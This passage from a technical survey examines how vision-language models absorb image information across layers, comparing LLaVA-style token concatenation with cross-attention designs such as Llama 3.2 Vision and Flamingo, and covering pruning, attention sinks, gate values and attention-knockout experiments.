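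### Reads and image updates

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViCA*, write a layer of a token-concatenation model in a way that keeps the two operations apart. Let $V$ hold the vectors at the image positions and $T$ those at the text positions, with the image first. Leaving out the output matrix and the separate heads, self-attention computes

$$V'=V+A_{VV}\,VW_V,\qquad T'=T+A_{TV}\,VW_V+A_{TT}\,TW_V .$$

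Each $A$ is a block of attention weights, and $A_{TV}$ holds the weights from text positions to image positions. The causal mask removes the text term from the first equation. The term with $A_{TV}$ is the read. The image update consists of the term with $A_{VV}$ and the feed-forward step at the image positions.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) splits each attention head's output exactly into a part from image positions and a part from text positions. The image part gives a definition of a read that has a direct equivalent in a cross-attention model. For text position $i$ in layer $\ell$,

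$$r_i^{(\ell)}=W_O\sum_{j\in V}a_{ij}\,v_j\quad\text{(token-concatenation)},$$

$$r_i^{(\ell)}=\tanh(g_\ell)\,W_O\sum_{j}a_{ij}\,W_Vx_j\quad\text{(cross-attention)}.$$

The second formula applies only at the cross-attention layers, and the read is zero at all other layers. Let $\mathcal C$ be the set of layers where a read is possible. $\mathcal C$ contains all 32 layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B and is $\{3,8,13,18,23,28,33,38\}$ in Llama 3.2 Vision 11B.

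The split is arithmetically exact, but it doesn't separate image information from text information, because text positions that have already taken in image information pass it on through the text part of the sum. A read therefore includes only the information that a position takes directly from the image.

### What happens to each of the four claims

The redundancy claim needs the least change. "Most image tokens are unnecessary" becomes "most image features are unnecessary", and an experimenter can delete features much as FastV deletes tokens. The result is a little easier to interpret because the language layers of a cross-attention model never mix image features, although the encoder has already mixed them, as has the Resampler in Flamingo. As before, redundancy doesn't show at what depth the model absorbs image information.

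The claim that text positions read the image mainly in the early layers still makes sense, but it has to refer to reads instead of layers. In Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, only 8 of the 40 layers can read the image, however the model is trained. The first three layers take in nothing from the image because Meta designed the model that way. The claim can only concern which of the eight possible reads the model learned to depend on.

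"The model can run without image tokens after layer $L$" doesn't apply literally to a cross-attention model, because its sequence has no image positions with residual streams to remove. The closest equivalent is that the cross-attention layers after $L$ don't need access to the image features. This claim is narrower because removing LLaVA's image tokens also stops later layers from updating them, while the language model in Llama 3.2 Vision never updates the image features.

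The storage claim still makes sense for a cross-attention model, since text positions pass through feed-forward layers in both designs, but it cannot refer to the same layers. Basu and colleagues found that LLaVA-7B looked up facts about a pictured building in layers 1 to 4. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the first three text layers run before cross-attention provides any image information. Those layers cannot look up the city of "this building" because the phrase could still refer to any building. The earliest that retrieval can begin is the feed-forward step of the first cross-attention block.

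Repeating the causal tracing on Llama 3.2 Vision would be a useful control because the model's first three text layers contain no information about the image. If restoring states in those layers recovered the right answer, it could only be because the phrase "this building" referred to the picture again and later cross-attention layers supplied the building's identity. The method would then have flagged layers without image information.

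### From image tokens to cross-attention

A token-concatenation model resembles a cross-attention model if it makes no image updates, so that $V$ stays at its input value $V^0$ in every layer. Liu and colleagues describe such image tokens as read-only memory. Each layer still applies its own matrices to $V^0$ to get keys and values, just as the cross-attention layers of Llama 3.2 Vision do with $X$.

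The text positions still use one softmax over image and text together. Kuo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Homogeneity of Vision and Text Tokens in Large Vision-and-Language Models*, show that this softmax is equivalent to two separate ones with a weighting between them. For one head and one text position with query $q$, group the terms by where the keys come from:

$$\sum_{j\in V\cup T}\frac{e^{q\cdot k_j}}{Z}\,v_j
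= m\sum_{j\in V}\frac{e^{q\cdot k_j}}{Z_V}\,v_j+(1-m)\sum_{j\in T}\frac{e^{q\cdot k_j}}{Z_T}\,v_j ,$$

where $Z_V$ and $Z_T$ are the sums of $e^{q\cdot k_j}$ over image and text positions, $Z=Z_V+Z_T$ and $m=Z_V/Z$. (The usual scaling by $\sqrt d$ is absorbed into $q$.) The first sum on the right is cross-attention from text to image, with weights that sum to one over the image. The second is ordinary self-attention among the text. Kuo and colleagues write the weighting as

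$$m=\operatorname{sigmoid}(\log Z_V-\log Z_T),$$

so $m$ rises when the query matches the image keys better than the text keys.

A token-concatenation model without image updates is thus a cross-attention model of a particular kind. For each head, attention adds the first line below to the residual stream, up to the output matrix, while Flamingo's cross-attention block adds the second and leaves self-attention to the next layer:

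$$m\,\mathrm{XA}(h,V^0)+(1-m)\,\mathrm{SA}(h,T)$$

$$\tanh(g)\,\mathrm{XA}(h,X)$$

XA stands for cross-attention and SA for self-attention. The factor $m$ varies across heads and words, and increasing the weight on the image reduces the weight on the text by the same amount. The gate $\tanh(g)$ is the same for every head and word and does not affect the weights within self-attention.

This difference affects how to run a blocking experiment. In a token-concatenation model, $m$ is the total attention weight on the image, and setting it to zero causes the distortion that Fan and colleagues identified. Blocking a whole read in Llama 3.2 Vision removes one term from a sum without rescaling the others.

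Blocking cross-attention layers may have another side effect. A cross-attention layer may add roughly the same vector for every picture, and later layers may depend on that vector even though it contains no information about the particular image. To separate the effect of losing this vector from the effect of losing image information, an experimenter can give the layers another picture's features instead of blocking them.

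Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, list what else separates the designs, in five steps that lead from cross-attention to token insertion:

1. Image and text share one set of attention matrices instead of having separate ones.
2. Text positions attend to image and text in the same softmax, and both kinds of token receive position information.
3. The model no longer needs extra attention layers for the image.
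4. Image vectors pass through the feed-forward layers and attend to earlier tokens, so they change from layer to layer.
5. Text positions can attend to all earlier images instead of only the latest.

Only step 4 introduces image updates. Steps 1 to 3 change how text positions read an image, and step 5 changes which images they read. The order of operations also differs. In Flamingo, text positions read the image before self-attention runs, so self-attention can pass the new content to other text positions immediately. In a token-concatenation layer, the two happen in parallel, so content read in one layer can't reach other text positions until the next.

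The relation holds between architectures, but a trained LLaVA's weights may still depend heavily on image updates, so freezing its image vectors could change its behavior. Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps about 99% of its average score when they retrain it with frozen image vectors, but the score drops far more when they freeze either half of the update without retraining. Even after retraining, the better design may depend on the amount of data. *GIT* (2022), a paper on an image-captioning model, reports that a cross-attention decoder did better with smaller training sets and concatenation did better with large ones. It suggests that this is because shared matrices are hard to learn from little data.

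### Three tests for either design

Let $S(A)$ be a model's score when it can read the image only in the layers in $A$, where $A$ is a subset of $\mathcal C$. The share of the image's benefit that remains, $R(k)$ for a cut after layer $k$, then extends to any set of layers:

$$R(A)=\frac{S(A)-S(\varnothing)}{S(\mathcal C)-S(\varnothing)}$$

In the cut-off test at layer $L$, $A$ contains the layers of $\mathcal C$ up to and including $L$. The late-start test blocks all reads before layer $L$ and keeps the rest. The single-window test blocks reads only in a window $W$ and measures the loss $1-R(\mathcal C\setminus W)$.

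The cut-off test shows whether early reads of the image are enough, and the late-start test shows whether later reads can replace them. The claim of early absorption holds only for a particular combination of the two results.

| Score with early reads only | Score with later reads only | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | early absorption |
| high | high | the reads duplicate one another, and depth matters little |
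| low | high | the model takes in what it needs later |
| low | low | the model needs both |

A high score on the cut-off test alone cannot distinguish the first row from the second. In the second row, the single-window test would also show small losses everywhere, even if the model depended entirely on the image, because reads outside the blocked window would compensate for it.

Lin and colleagues ran a cut-off test on LLaVA-1.5-7B when they removed the image after layer 16, and the model's MME score did not drop. Fan and colleagues effectively ran a late-start test on the same model when they used a single image token in layers 1 to 7, and its GQA score fell by less than half a point. Together, these results place the necessary reads of the image between layers 8 and 16, although the two tests used different benchmarks.

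Any threshold for "early" is somewhat arbitrary, but it should be set before the experiment. It would be reasonable to call absorption early if reads in the first quarter of the text layers preserve at least 95% of the image's benefit and the later reads alone preserve clearly less. In Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, the first quarter contains two reads.

A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one because only a failed test has another plausible explanation. Neither Llama 3.2 Vision nor LLaVA was trained with half its reads missing, so removing them may give later layers a residual stream unlike those they were trained on. That could lower the score even if the early reads had supplied everything the answer needed.

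### Prompt text and generated tokens

Every read has a position as well as a layer, and "early" can refer to either. In the stronger version of early absorption, image information enters the prompt's text tokens before the answer begins, and generated tokens get it from the prompt through self-attention. In the weaker version, every generated token reads the image directly, but only in the first few layers of $\mathcal C$. A cut-off test that blocks reads in later layers at all positions cannot distinguish the two versions.

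Separating the two versions of the claim requires running each test on the prompt's positions and on the generated positions independently. Blocking all attention from generated tokens to the image, while leaving the prompt's attention to it intact, tests the stronger version. Fan and colleagues did this in LLaVA by deleting the image from the cache. The equivalent for Llama 3.2 Vision is to set the cross-attention update to zero from the first generated token on. Questions with one-token answers can't be used for this test, because the last prompt position produces the answer before any generated token is processed.

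Late reads at most prompt positions have little chance to affect the answer. In Llama 3.2 Vision, only one text layer follows the last cross-attention layer, so whatever a word in the middle of the question reads at layer 38 can reach the answer only through self-attention in layer 39. The last prompt position and the generated tokens use their own reads at layer 38 directly. In a cut-off test, removing the last read or two from the question's earlier words should therefore have little effect on the answer, even if the model doesn't tend to absorb image information early.

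Text positions can hold image content for later use. In Böhle and colleagues' video model, each text position attends only to the latest frame. A marker after every frame, called a gist token, also attends to that frame, and later text can attend to the markers but not to the old frames. Across six scores on video benchmarks, this model averaged about 64, compared with 66 for the same design with direct access to all frames, though some questions about a video need only its last frame or no frame. Böhle and colleagues also trained the model to work this way, and Llama 3.2 Vision may rely much less on its prompt to hold image content.

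### Forty layers and eight reads

The cut-off test on Llama 3.2 Vision 11B can give only nine different results, because the score can change only when the cut passes a cross-attention layer. Some appear here, with layers numbered from 0 as in the model's configuration.

| Image available up to | Reads left | Text layers before the last of these reads | Share of benefit $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer 2 | 0 | – | 0 by construction |
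| layers 3–7 | 1 | 3 of 32 | unknown until tested |
| layers 8–12 | 2 | 7 of 32 | unknown until tested |
| layers 18–22 | 4 | 15 of 32 | unknown until tested |
| layers 33–37 | 7 | 27 of 32 | unknown until tested |
| layers 38–39 | 8 | 31 of 32 | 1 by construction |

Cutting off the image after layer 2 of Llama 3.2 Vision removes it before the model has used it. The score would equal the score without an image, which could be misread as evidence that the model absorbs images late. The late-start test is also misleading at this depth. Blocking all reads before layer 3 blocks nothing, so the score would not change and the model would pass. In LLaVA, both tests would be informative at this depth.

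After the first read, the result could be anywhere from no benefit to the full benefit. A high value would mean that one read per position, followed by 29 text layers, is enough for the benchmark. That read works under two limits. Its queries come from three text layers that have had no contact with the image, so what each position looks for depends on the wording alone. The amount it can bring in is also small. With 32 heads, 20 text positions receive 640 weighted averages from as many as 6,404 image features. That might well be enough to name an animal, but probably not to transcribe a page. (Generated tokens add to this, since each one makes its own first read.)

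The second read, at layer 8, is the first whose queries can depend on the image. To answer a question about the object to the left of a cup, the model could find the cup at layer 3, pass its location between text positions in layers 4 to 7, and then read the region to its left at layer 8. If the score were much higher after two reads than after one, this image-guided search could explain the difference, but so could the extra capacity of a second read.

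FastV removes half of LLaVA's image tokens "after layer 2", and at least four points in Llama 3.2 Vision could count as the equivalent. Layer 2 itself and the point at the same share of depth, about 6%, both come before the model has read the image. The first read is at layer 3. The second, which matches the number of reads in LLaVA's first two layers, is at layer 8, when seven of the 32 text layers (22%) have run. None of these is a true equivalent, because LLaVA's first two layers also update the image tokens twice, and Llama 3.2 Vision has no matching updates. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) prunes image features after the first cross-attention layer, which is a sensible engineering choice but corresponds to FastV's layer 2 only in being near the start.

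Flamingo is a cross-attention model that doesn't have this problem. The next table gives the number of reads available up to a given text layer, including a read placed just before that layer.

| Model | Up to text layer 2 | Up to text layer 4 | First half of text layers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Flamingo-3B | 2 | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| Flamingo-9B | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
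| Flamingo-80B | 1 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 |

Flamingo-3B has a cross-attention block before every text layer, so it can take the same cut-off test as LLaVA, and each cut-off layer allows a different number of reads. Its first read is more limited than the one in Llama 3.2 Vision because no self-attention has run yet. The query at the word "car" is therefore the same whether the question asks about the car's colour or its driver. The larger Flamingo models also read once before the first text layer, but they do not read again until four or seven text layers later. A result such as "one read is enough" would describe different computations in Flamingo-80B and Llama 3.2 Vision.

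### How much processing the image has already had

Layer numbers measure the depth of the text. The image has its own depth, which includes the encoder, and in LLaVA the two increase together. If reading the image works better at layer 15 than at layer 5, the reason could be that the question is clearer by then or that the image vectors are more useful. Fan and colleagues suggest a reason of the second kind, that the shallow layers convert image vectors into a usable form.

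In a cross-attention model, the text representations change from one language-model layer to the next, but the image features stay the same. If Llama 3.2 Vision depends more on its third cross-attention layer than on its first, the cause must therefore be in the text representations or in the weights of those layers. In LLaVA, ruling out changes in the image vectors as the cause would require intervening on them.

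Comparing the two designs is harder for the same reason. Kuo and colleagues argue that an image encoder has already combined information across the picture, so it is redundant for the language model to do it again. They report similar performance when each image token can attend only to itself. If they are right, a stronger encoder could do what the first quarter of LLaVA's layers does, and a cross-attention model might be able to use the encoder's output immediately. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the text first reads the image at layer 3 of the language model, but the image has already passed through 40 encoder blocks by then.

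Image information that the model reads at a late layer isn't necessarily highly processed. The features also include vectors from early encoder layers, so at layer 38 the model can read something close to edges and textures, with only two language-model layers left before the output.

Flamingo's Resampler further complicates the comparison because it condenses the image before any text is involved. Much of the selection that LLaVA's text positions make through attention has therefore already happened, without regard to the question. LLaVA-Mini's extra layers do something similar but also use the prompt. LLaVA-Mini absorbs most of the image at depth zero if depth is measured from the language model's first layer. The same computation can be classed as early, middle or outside the language model, depending on where the measurement starts.

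### Is the question ill-posed?

There is a good case that the claim can't be stated for a cross-attention model. The original claim was about image tokens that pass through the network beside the text and stop being useful at some depth, and a cross-attention model has no such tokens. Its designers also largely determine where image information is absorbed when they choose where to put the cross-attention layers. For example, Alayrac and colleagues tried a version of Flamingo-3B with a single cross-attention block in the middle, so the text could absorb the image only at that layer. The practical motive is weaker too, since dropping image features saves less computation than dropping LLaVA's image tokens. Lee and colleagues add that pruning methods for token-concatenation models cannot be applied directly, because the relation between image and text in cross-attention isn't causal.

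The claim could be restated in terms of text positions, which have residual streams in both designs. In either design, we can ask whether those positions hold enough information after some depth to answer without reading the image again. The architecture alone settles this only if no later layer can read the image. Llama 3.2 Vision can still do so at layer 38, and whether it needs to remains unknown until someone tests it with that read blocked.

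The algebra supports this view. Removing a token-concatenation model's image updates, separating its softmax and then deleting some of its reads turns it into a cross-attention model. Each change alters the computation, but we can still ask whether the model needs the image after a given layer. If that question makes sense for LLaVA, it should also make sense for the cross-attention model. The answer would also have practical value. Lee and colleagues found that the image's cached keys and values take up more memory than the text's until the text becomes long. A model that needed only the first four of its eight reads could do without half of that image cache.

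The second case is stronger, provided that the claim is stated without layer numbers such as "after layer 2" and without reference to dropping image tokens. The claim would then be that a cross-attention model needs only the first few of its $N$ reads, and that the later reads cannot replace them. This could be false for Llama 3.2 Vision and true for Flamingo-3B, or true for short answers and false for long descriptions.

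## Attention maps, gate values and feature pruning

Attention weights and gate values are the easiest evidence to collect on how a cross-attention model uses an image, because a researcher can record them without changing the computation. Lee and colleagues recorded the attention weights of Llama 3.2 Vision to find image features they could remove and so reduce the model's memory use.

### The same image features in every layer

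They gave the 11B model a 384-by-384-pixel image, which yields 1,601 image features. For each cross-attention layer, they summed the attention weights across all heads and drew the result as a grid, with a row for each text position and a column for each image feature.

The grids had vertical stripes because a small set of image features received much of the attention weight at every text position, regardless of the word. The stripes stayed in nearly the same places from one cross-attention layer to the next. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model may settle on a fixed attention pattern early and change it little afterwards.

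This resembles the early-layer claim, but the maps show which features the model attends to, not what information it extracts from them. Adding up 32 heads can also hide a few whose attention changes with the word being processed. Such heads probably exist, since Graphcore Research found attention on the laptop at the word "laptop" in the layer at index 33. Lee and colleagues show the maps for a single picture and report no measure of how similar the layers are.

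### Keeping the most attended features

If every cross-attention layer attends to the same image features, the first layer is enough to identify them. Lee and colleagues built Trimmed Llama on this idea. The method processes the whole image in the first cross-attention layer, chooses which features to keep, and removes the rest from all later cross-attention layers. The model needs no retraining.

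Each head makes its own choice. For head $h$ and image feature $i$, the method adds up the attention weights from the $m$ text positions in the prompt:

$$p_i^h=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_{ji}^{h}$$

For each head, the method then selects the highest-scoring features, up to a fixed fraction $K$ of the total, and keeps every feature selected for at least one head.

Suppose there are eight image features, three text positions and two heads. With $K=0.25$, each head selects two features. Each head's scores sum to three because each text position distributes a total weight of one.

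| Image feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Head B | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Sum | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Head A selects features 1 and 2, and head B selects features 1 and 5. The method keeps features 1, 2 and 5, which is 37.5% of the image even though $K$ is 25%. Keeping the three features with the highest sums would have replaced feature 5 with feature 3, which is in neither head's top two. Selecting features separately for each head keeps those that only one head uses.

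The share of features kept also shows how much the heads' selections overlap. If all 32 heads selected the same features, the share would equal $K$. If they selected features independently at random, it would be $1-(1-K)^{32}$, or 81% for $K=0.05$. The actual share at that setting was 14% on SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. The selections in the first cross-attention layer therefore overlap far more than they would by chance, which fits the stripes, but they aren't identical.

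The table gives the scores, with the average share of features kept in parentheses. MMVP contains questions about pairs of images that CLIP, a widely used image encoder, encodes almost identically even though people can see the differences. LLaVA-Bench contains questions with open-ended answers.

| Model | $K$ | SEED-Bench | MME | MMVP | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11B | all features | 72.6 | 1685.9 | 46.7 | 88.3 |
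| 11B | 0.25 | 72.3 (62%) | 1687.3 (65%) | 47.3 (62%) | 88.1 (73%) |
| 11B | 0.20 | 72.1 (52%) | 1682.8 (54%) | 47.3 (47%) | 87.3 (62%) |
| 11B | 0.15 | 71.4 (41%) | 1669.1 (42%) | 45.3 (37%) | 88.3 (49%) |
| 11B | 0.10 | 69.8 (28%) | 1675.8 (29%) | 39.3 (27%) | 84.9 (35%) |
| 11B | 0.05 | 62.3 (14%) | 1586.1 (16%) | 33.0 (14%) | 83.5 (21%) |
| 90B | all features | 76.3 | 2029.2 | 56.7 | 92.0 |
| 90B | 0.25 | 75.9 (74%) | 2034.2 (72%) | 54.7 (71%) | 93.9 (75%) |
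| 90B | 0.15 | 75.4 (51%) | 2065.2 (48%) | 56.6 (46%) | 92.2 (52%) |

With about half of the features, both models score close to normal on all four benchmarks. Some of the pruned scores are higher than the originals, so differences of a point or so probably mean little. Below 40%, the effect of pruning varies by benchmark. The 11B model loses 7 points on MMVP with 27% of the features, while its MME score barely changes with 29%. That makes sense if MMVP depends on small details, which the remaining features are less likely to cover. Lee and colleagues did not prune the 90B model below about half.

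They give no scores without an image, so we can only estimate how much of the image's benefit survives pruning. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) tested seven token-concatenation models, which scored between 36 and 41 on SEED-Bench without the image. If Llama 3.2 Vision 11B would also score about 40, it keeps roughly 96% of the image's benefit with 41% of the features and 68% with 14%, so the drop to 62.3 is a larger loss than it appears from the raw scores.

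The time saved depends on how many requests the model processes together. Removing half of the image features cut the time to the first word by 4% for a single request and by 20% for a batch of 32. The results apply to models with thousands of image features. Lee and colleagues left out the earlier OpenFlamingo and Otter because those models have few. Flamingo's Resampler already reduces the image to 64 vectors, so there may be much less to remove.

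### Regular halving does nearly as well

Lee and colleagues compared their rule with two that ignore attention. One removes half of the features at random, and the other keeps every second feature in a fixed pattern. On SEED-Bench, they report a score of 71.4 for their rule with 41% of the features and 71.8 for the fixed pattern with 50%. The next table instead uses the Trimmed Llama setting that keeps closest to half of the features on each benchmark.

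| 11B model | All features | Random half | Every second feature | Most attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-Bench | 72.6 | 67.0 | 71.8 | 72.1 (52%) |
| MME | 1685.9 | 1537.1 | 1627.7 | 1682.8 (54%) |
| MMVP | 46.7 | 44.7 | 46.0 | 47.3 (47%) |
| LLaVA-Bench | 88.3 | 83.2 | 85.9 | 88.3 (49%) |

On SEED-Bench, the attention-based rule scores only 0.3 points higher than a pattern that ignores the picture and the question. Most of the rule's success there must come from neighbouring patches carrying similar information. If the features are in the usual order, row by row with 40 patches to a row, keeping every second one removes alternate columns, so each missing patch still has a neighbour on its left or right.

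The fixed pattern does worse on the other benchmarks, by 55 points on MME and 2.4 on LLaVA-Bench, so attention seems to help indicate which features matter, at least for these two tasks. Lee and colleagues think the answer choices in SEED-Bench make its questions easier. Comparing attention with the fixed pattern would be more informative at 14%, where a regular pattern leaves real gaps, but they ran the controls only at 50%.

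The poor result of random halving is harder to explain. It leaves some holes where a patch and its four neighbours are all missing, but these affect only about 3% of the picture. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, random halving before the first layer lowered the average score by less than a point, though on different benchmarks. Llama 3.2 Vision seems more sensitive to which features it loses.

### Redundant features or redundant reads

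Trimmed Llama shows that many image features are redundant. Lee and colleagues write that the model selects most of its features in the earlier layers, but this doesn't establish that the later reads are redundant too, because every later cross-attention layer still reads the kept features. In the 11B model, a text position still has eight reads. Even if the answer depended entirely on the read at layer 33, pruning could leave the score unchanged as long as the necessary features survived.

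The stripes also don't show that later reads repeat earlier ones. If a head gave exactly the same weights in two layers, it would form the same weighted average of the image features, $\bar x=\sum_i a_i x_i$, in both. But each layer multiplies that average by its own value matrix, so the first might extract colour and the second the letters on a sign. A single layer cannot extract everything, because each feature has 4,096 numbers, while the eight sets of values in a cross-attention layer have 128 each, or 1,024 in total. The features also combine six levels of the image encoder, so different layers can take different information from the same patch.

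Switching off whole cross-attention layers directly tests how much the model relies on them. Palacios and colleagues found that the 90B model reached 103.5% of its normal score with only the cross-attention layers between indices 10 and 65 active, and 39.5% with only the other cross-attention layers active, so the cross-attention layers in this model are not interchangeable.

### Could the stripes be attention sinks?

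Lee and colleagues interpret the striped features as important for the picture as a whole. These features could also be attention sinks, which receive weight but contribute little. Sinks are particularly useful in cross-attention because each head has to put its full weight on the image even at words such as "the" or "of", and the gate can't turn off a single head at a single word. When a head has no relevant image information to add, it can avoid adding noise by putting its weight on a feature whose value vector is close to zero.

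Sinks are common among the image tokens of other models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined ten vision-language models, each at the layer where sinks were strongest. In seven, sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image, and in the other three at most 12%. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models. The share was 2% in one and 24% in the other, which suggests that the language model determines whether sinks form.

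In one model from that study, most layers attend only within a sliding window, so the question is too far from the text token that normally serves as a sink. In these layers, a few image tokens received 63% to 81% of the attention within the image. In the layers that could reach the text sink, no image token received a large share. A cross-attention layer cannot reach a text sink because its softmax includes no text. By analogy, Llama 3.2 Vision should need image features as sinks in all of its cross-attention layers, but no one appears to have tested this.

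Some evidence points the other way. In the token-concatenation models studied in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), image tokens began to behave as sinks only after layer 2 of the language model, which gave little attention to the image encoder's sinks. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) also distinguishes sinks that come from the encoder from sinks that arise in the language model. Llama 3.2 Vision's language layers don't update the image tokens, so they can't create sinks this way. But *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* also found that the tokens that later became sinks were nearly identical across images before the language model processed them. A cross-attention layer could learn a key matrix that picks out such a nearly constant vector, so these tokens could act as sinks without being updated.

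The stripes could mark either useful image features or attention sinks. *SAGE* (2026) compared a vision-language model's attention maps for three different prompts and found that the early and final layers attended to almost the same regions each time, while attention in the middle layers changed with the prompt. It classes the unchanging regions as sinks. Lee and colleagues' stripes also stay the same whatever the word. But their pictures of pruned images show that the method tends to keep written text and everyday objects, so at least some of the kept features have useful content. Measuring the value vectors at the stripes would help show whether they are sinks, since a sink's value vectors should be small or nearly the same for every picture.

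Sinks would change how to interpret the pruning results. Removing a sink would inflate the weights on the remaining features, much as blocking the image does to the text tokens in LLaVA. A rule that keeps the most attended features also keeps the sinks, so it might work partly because it avoids this distortion. Random halving removes any given sink half the time. This could be why it hurts Llama 3.2 Vision more than LLaVA-1.5, where text tokens can act as sinks instead in most of the layers that Fan and colleagues tested. This explanation is only a guess, because the fixed pattern does well even though it would keep the sinks only by luck.

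### Attention weight and importance

Even without sinks, a high attention weight may be weak evidence of what the answer depends on. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (2025) compared attention weights with what the answer depended on in ten token-concatenation models. For each model, Kim, Kang and colleagues used 200 photographs whose main object it had named correctly. Cutting off one head at a time from the image revealed little. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score, probably because other heads compensated.

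They therefore cut off many random groups of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

$$\hat\pi(x)=x^{\top}\theta+b$$

Here $x$ has a 1 for each head that can still read the image and a 0 for each that can't, $\hat\pi$ is the predicted score of the answer, and $\theta$ holds the estimated contribution of each head. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was above 0.88 in every model. To cut off a head, they replaced the image's keys and values with average ones, which avoids some of the distortion caused by setting the attention to zero.

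A head's contribution did not correlate significantly with the attention it gave the image. In the LLaVA models, early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed little. Kim and colleagues also applied the method to image tokens rather than heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a token's contribution correlated at 0.70 with the attention it received, although many highly attended tokens were unnecessary.

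None of the ten models uses cross-attention, and naming an object is an easy task, so these numbers don't transfer directly to Llama 3.2 Vision. The result for tokens fits the pruning experiment, in which attention was a useful but imperfect guide to which features to keep. The result for heads applies even more strongly to cross-attention. In LLaVA, the share of attention that goes to the image varies between heads but turned out to be a poor measure of their importance. In a cross-attention layer, that share is the same for every head, so it can't distinguish an important head from a useless one, or an early read from a late one.

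### Gate values in Flamingo-3B

A gate looks like a more direct measure, since it scales everything that cross-attention adds to the residual stream. Alayrac and colleagues plotted the absolute value of $\tanh(\alpha)$ for layers of Flamingo-3B throughout training. The values rose quickly from zero, which they took as a sign that all layers use the image, and tended to be larger in deeper layers. If gates measured the flow of image information, the larger values would count against early absorption, because deeper layers would be adding more of that information.

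Alayrac and colleagues warned against strong conclusions, because the scale of the vectors before the gate may also vary with depth. A layer with a gate of 0.2 and an attention output of length 10 adds a vector of length 2, while a layer with a gate of 0.8 and an output of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.8. Halving $\tanh(\alpha)$ and doubling the output matrix $W_O$ would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so a gate's value can only be interpreted together with the matrix it multiplies.

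The residual stream usually grows in norm with depth as each layer adds to it, so a later layer has to add a longer vector to change the stream's direction by the same amount. This alone could make the gate values increase with depth, even if every layer contributed equally.

A cross-attention layer with a wide-open gate may also add nearly the same vector for every image, so an open gate doesn't show that the layer conveys anything about the particular picture. The feed-forward gate is even less informative, because the step it scales doesn't depend on image input.

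Gate values are also hard to compare between models whose language layers were trained differently. Flamingo's language layers stayed frozen, so only the new blocks could adapt. The OpenMOSS team's *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 12 cross-attention layers and tanh gates that start at zero. After an initial stage, the team trained the language layers as well. Those layers could learn to amplify a small image signal, which would let a small gate have a large effect.

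No comparable plot seems to exist for OpenFlamingo, an open reproduction of Flamingo, or for Llama 3.2 Vision. The weights of both are public, as are those of IDEFICS, Hugging Face's version of Flamingo, so anyone could read off the gates. A more useful quantity would compare what a layer adds for two different pictures, with features $X$ and $X'$, at the same residual stream $h$:

$$D_\ell=\frac{\left\lVert\tanh(g_\ell)\left[\mathrm{XA}_\ell(h,X)-\mathrm{XA}_\ell(h,X')\right]\right\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

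$D_\ell$ is zero for a layer that adds the same vector for every image, and it accounts for the output matrix and the length of the residual stream. It could still be large if later layers never use the difference, so testing whether the answer depends on a layer's read of the image requires blocking that read.

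## Blocking access to the image, layer by layer

Two studies from one research group, based mainly at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, use attention knockout to trace how image information moves through Llama 3.2 Vision.

In the earlier study, *Tracing Information Flow in LLaMA Vision*, Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2025) gave the model open-ended and multiple-choice questions about natural images, as well as questions about documents. They describe four stages, in which the model interprets the question, combines it with the image in the early to middle layers, reasons about the task using the combined representation, and predicts the answer.

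Part of this order is built into the architecture, because three text layers run before the first cross-attention layer. The architecture doesn't set the depth of the second stage, which varied with the task. On document questions, the model combined image and text later, after it had processed the meaning of the question.

The image features never change in Llama 3.2 Vision, so they can't cause the delay. One plausible reason is that a page can contain hundreds of words when the answer needs only one or two. A query is unlikely to find those words if it doesn't yet reflect what the question asks for.

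### Four links to block

The second study, *FG-TRACER* (Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues, 2026), covers longer answers. It compares Llama 3.2 Vision 11B with two token-concatenation models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by blocking one of four attention links at a time.

| Link | What blocking it does |
|---|---|
| image to text | stops every text position except the last from attending to the image |
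| image to last | stops the last position from attending to the image |
| text to last | stops the last position from attending to earlier text |
| last to last | stops the last position from attending to itself |

The last position predicts the next token, so it moves forward by one with each token of the answer. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the two links from the image exist only in the eight cross-attention layers, and the other two links run through ordinary self-attention.

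Saporita and colleagues blocked a link in a window of nine layers, centred on each layer in turn, and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used the same window width on LLaVA.

The experiments used three datasets. TextVQA contains questions about writing in photographs, such as the name on a shop sign. COCO 2014 contains photographs for the models to caption. ChartQA contains questions about charts, and for these the models were prompted to write out their reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting).

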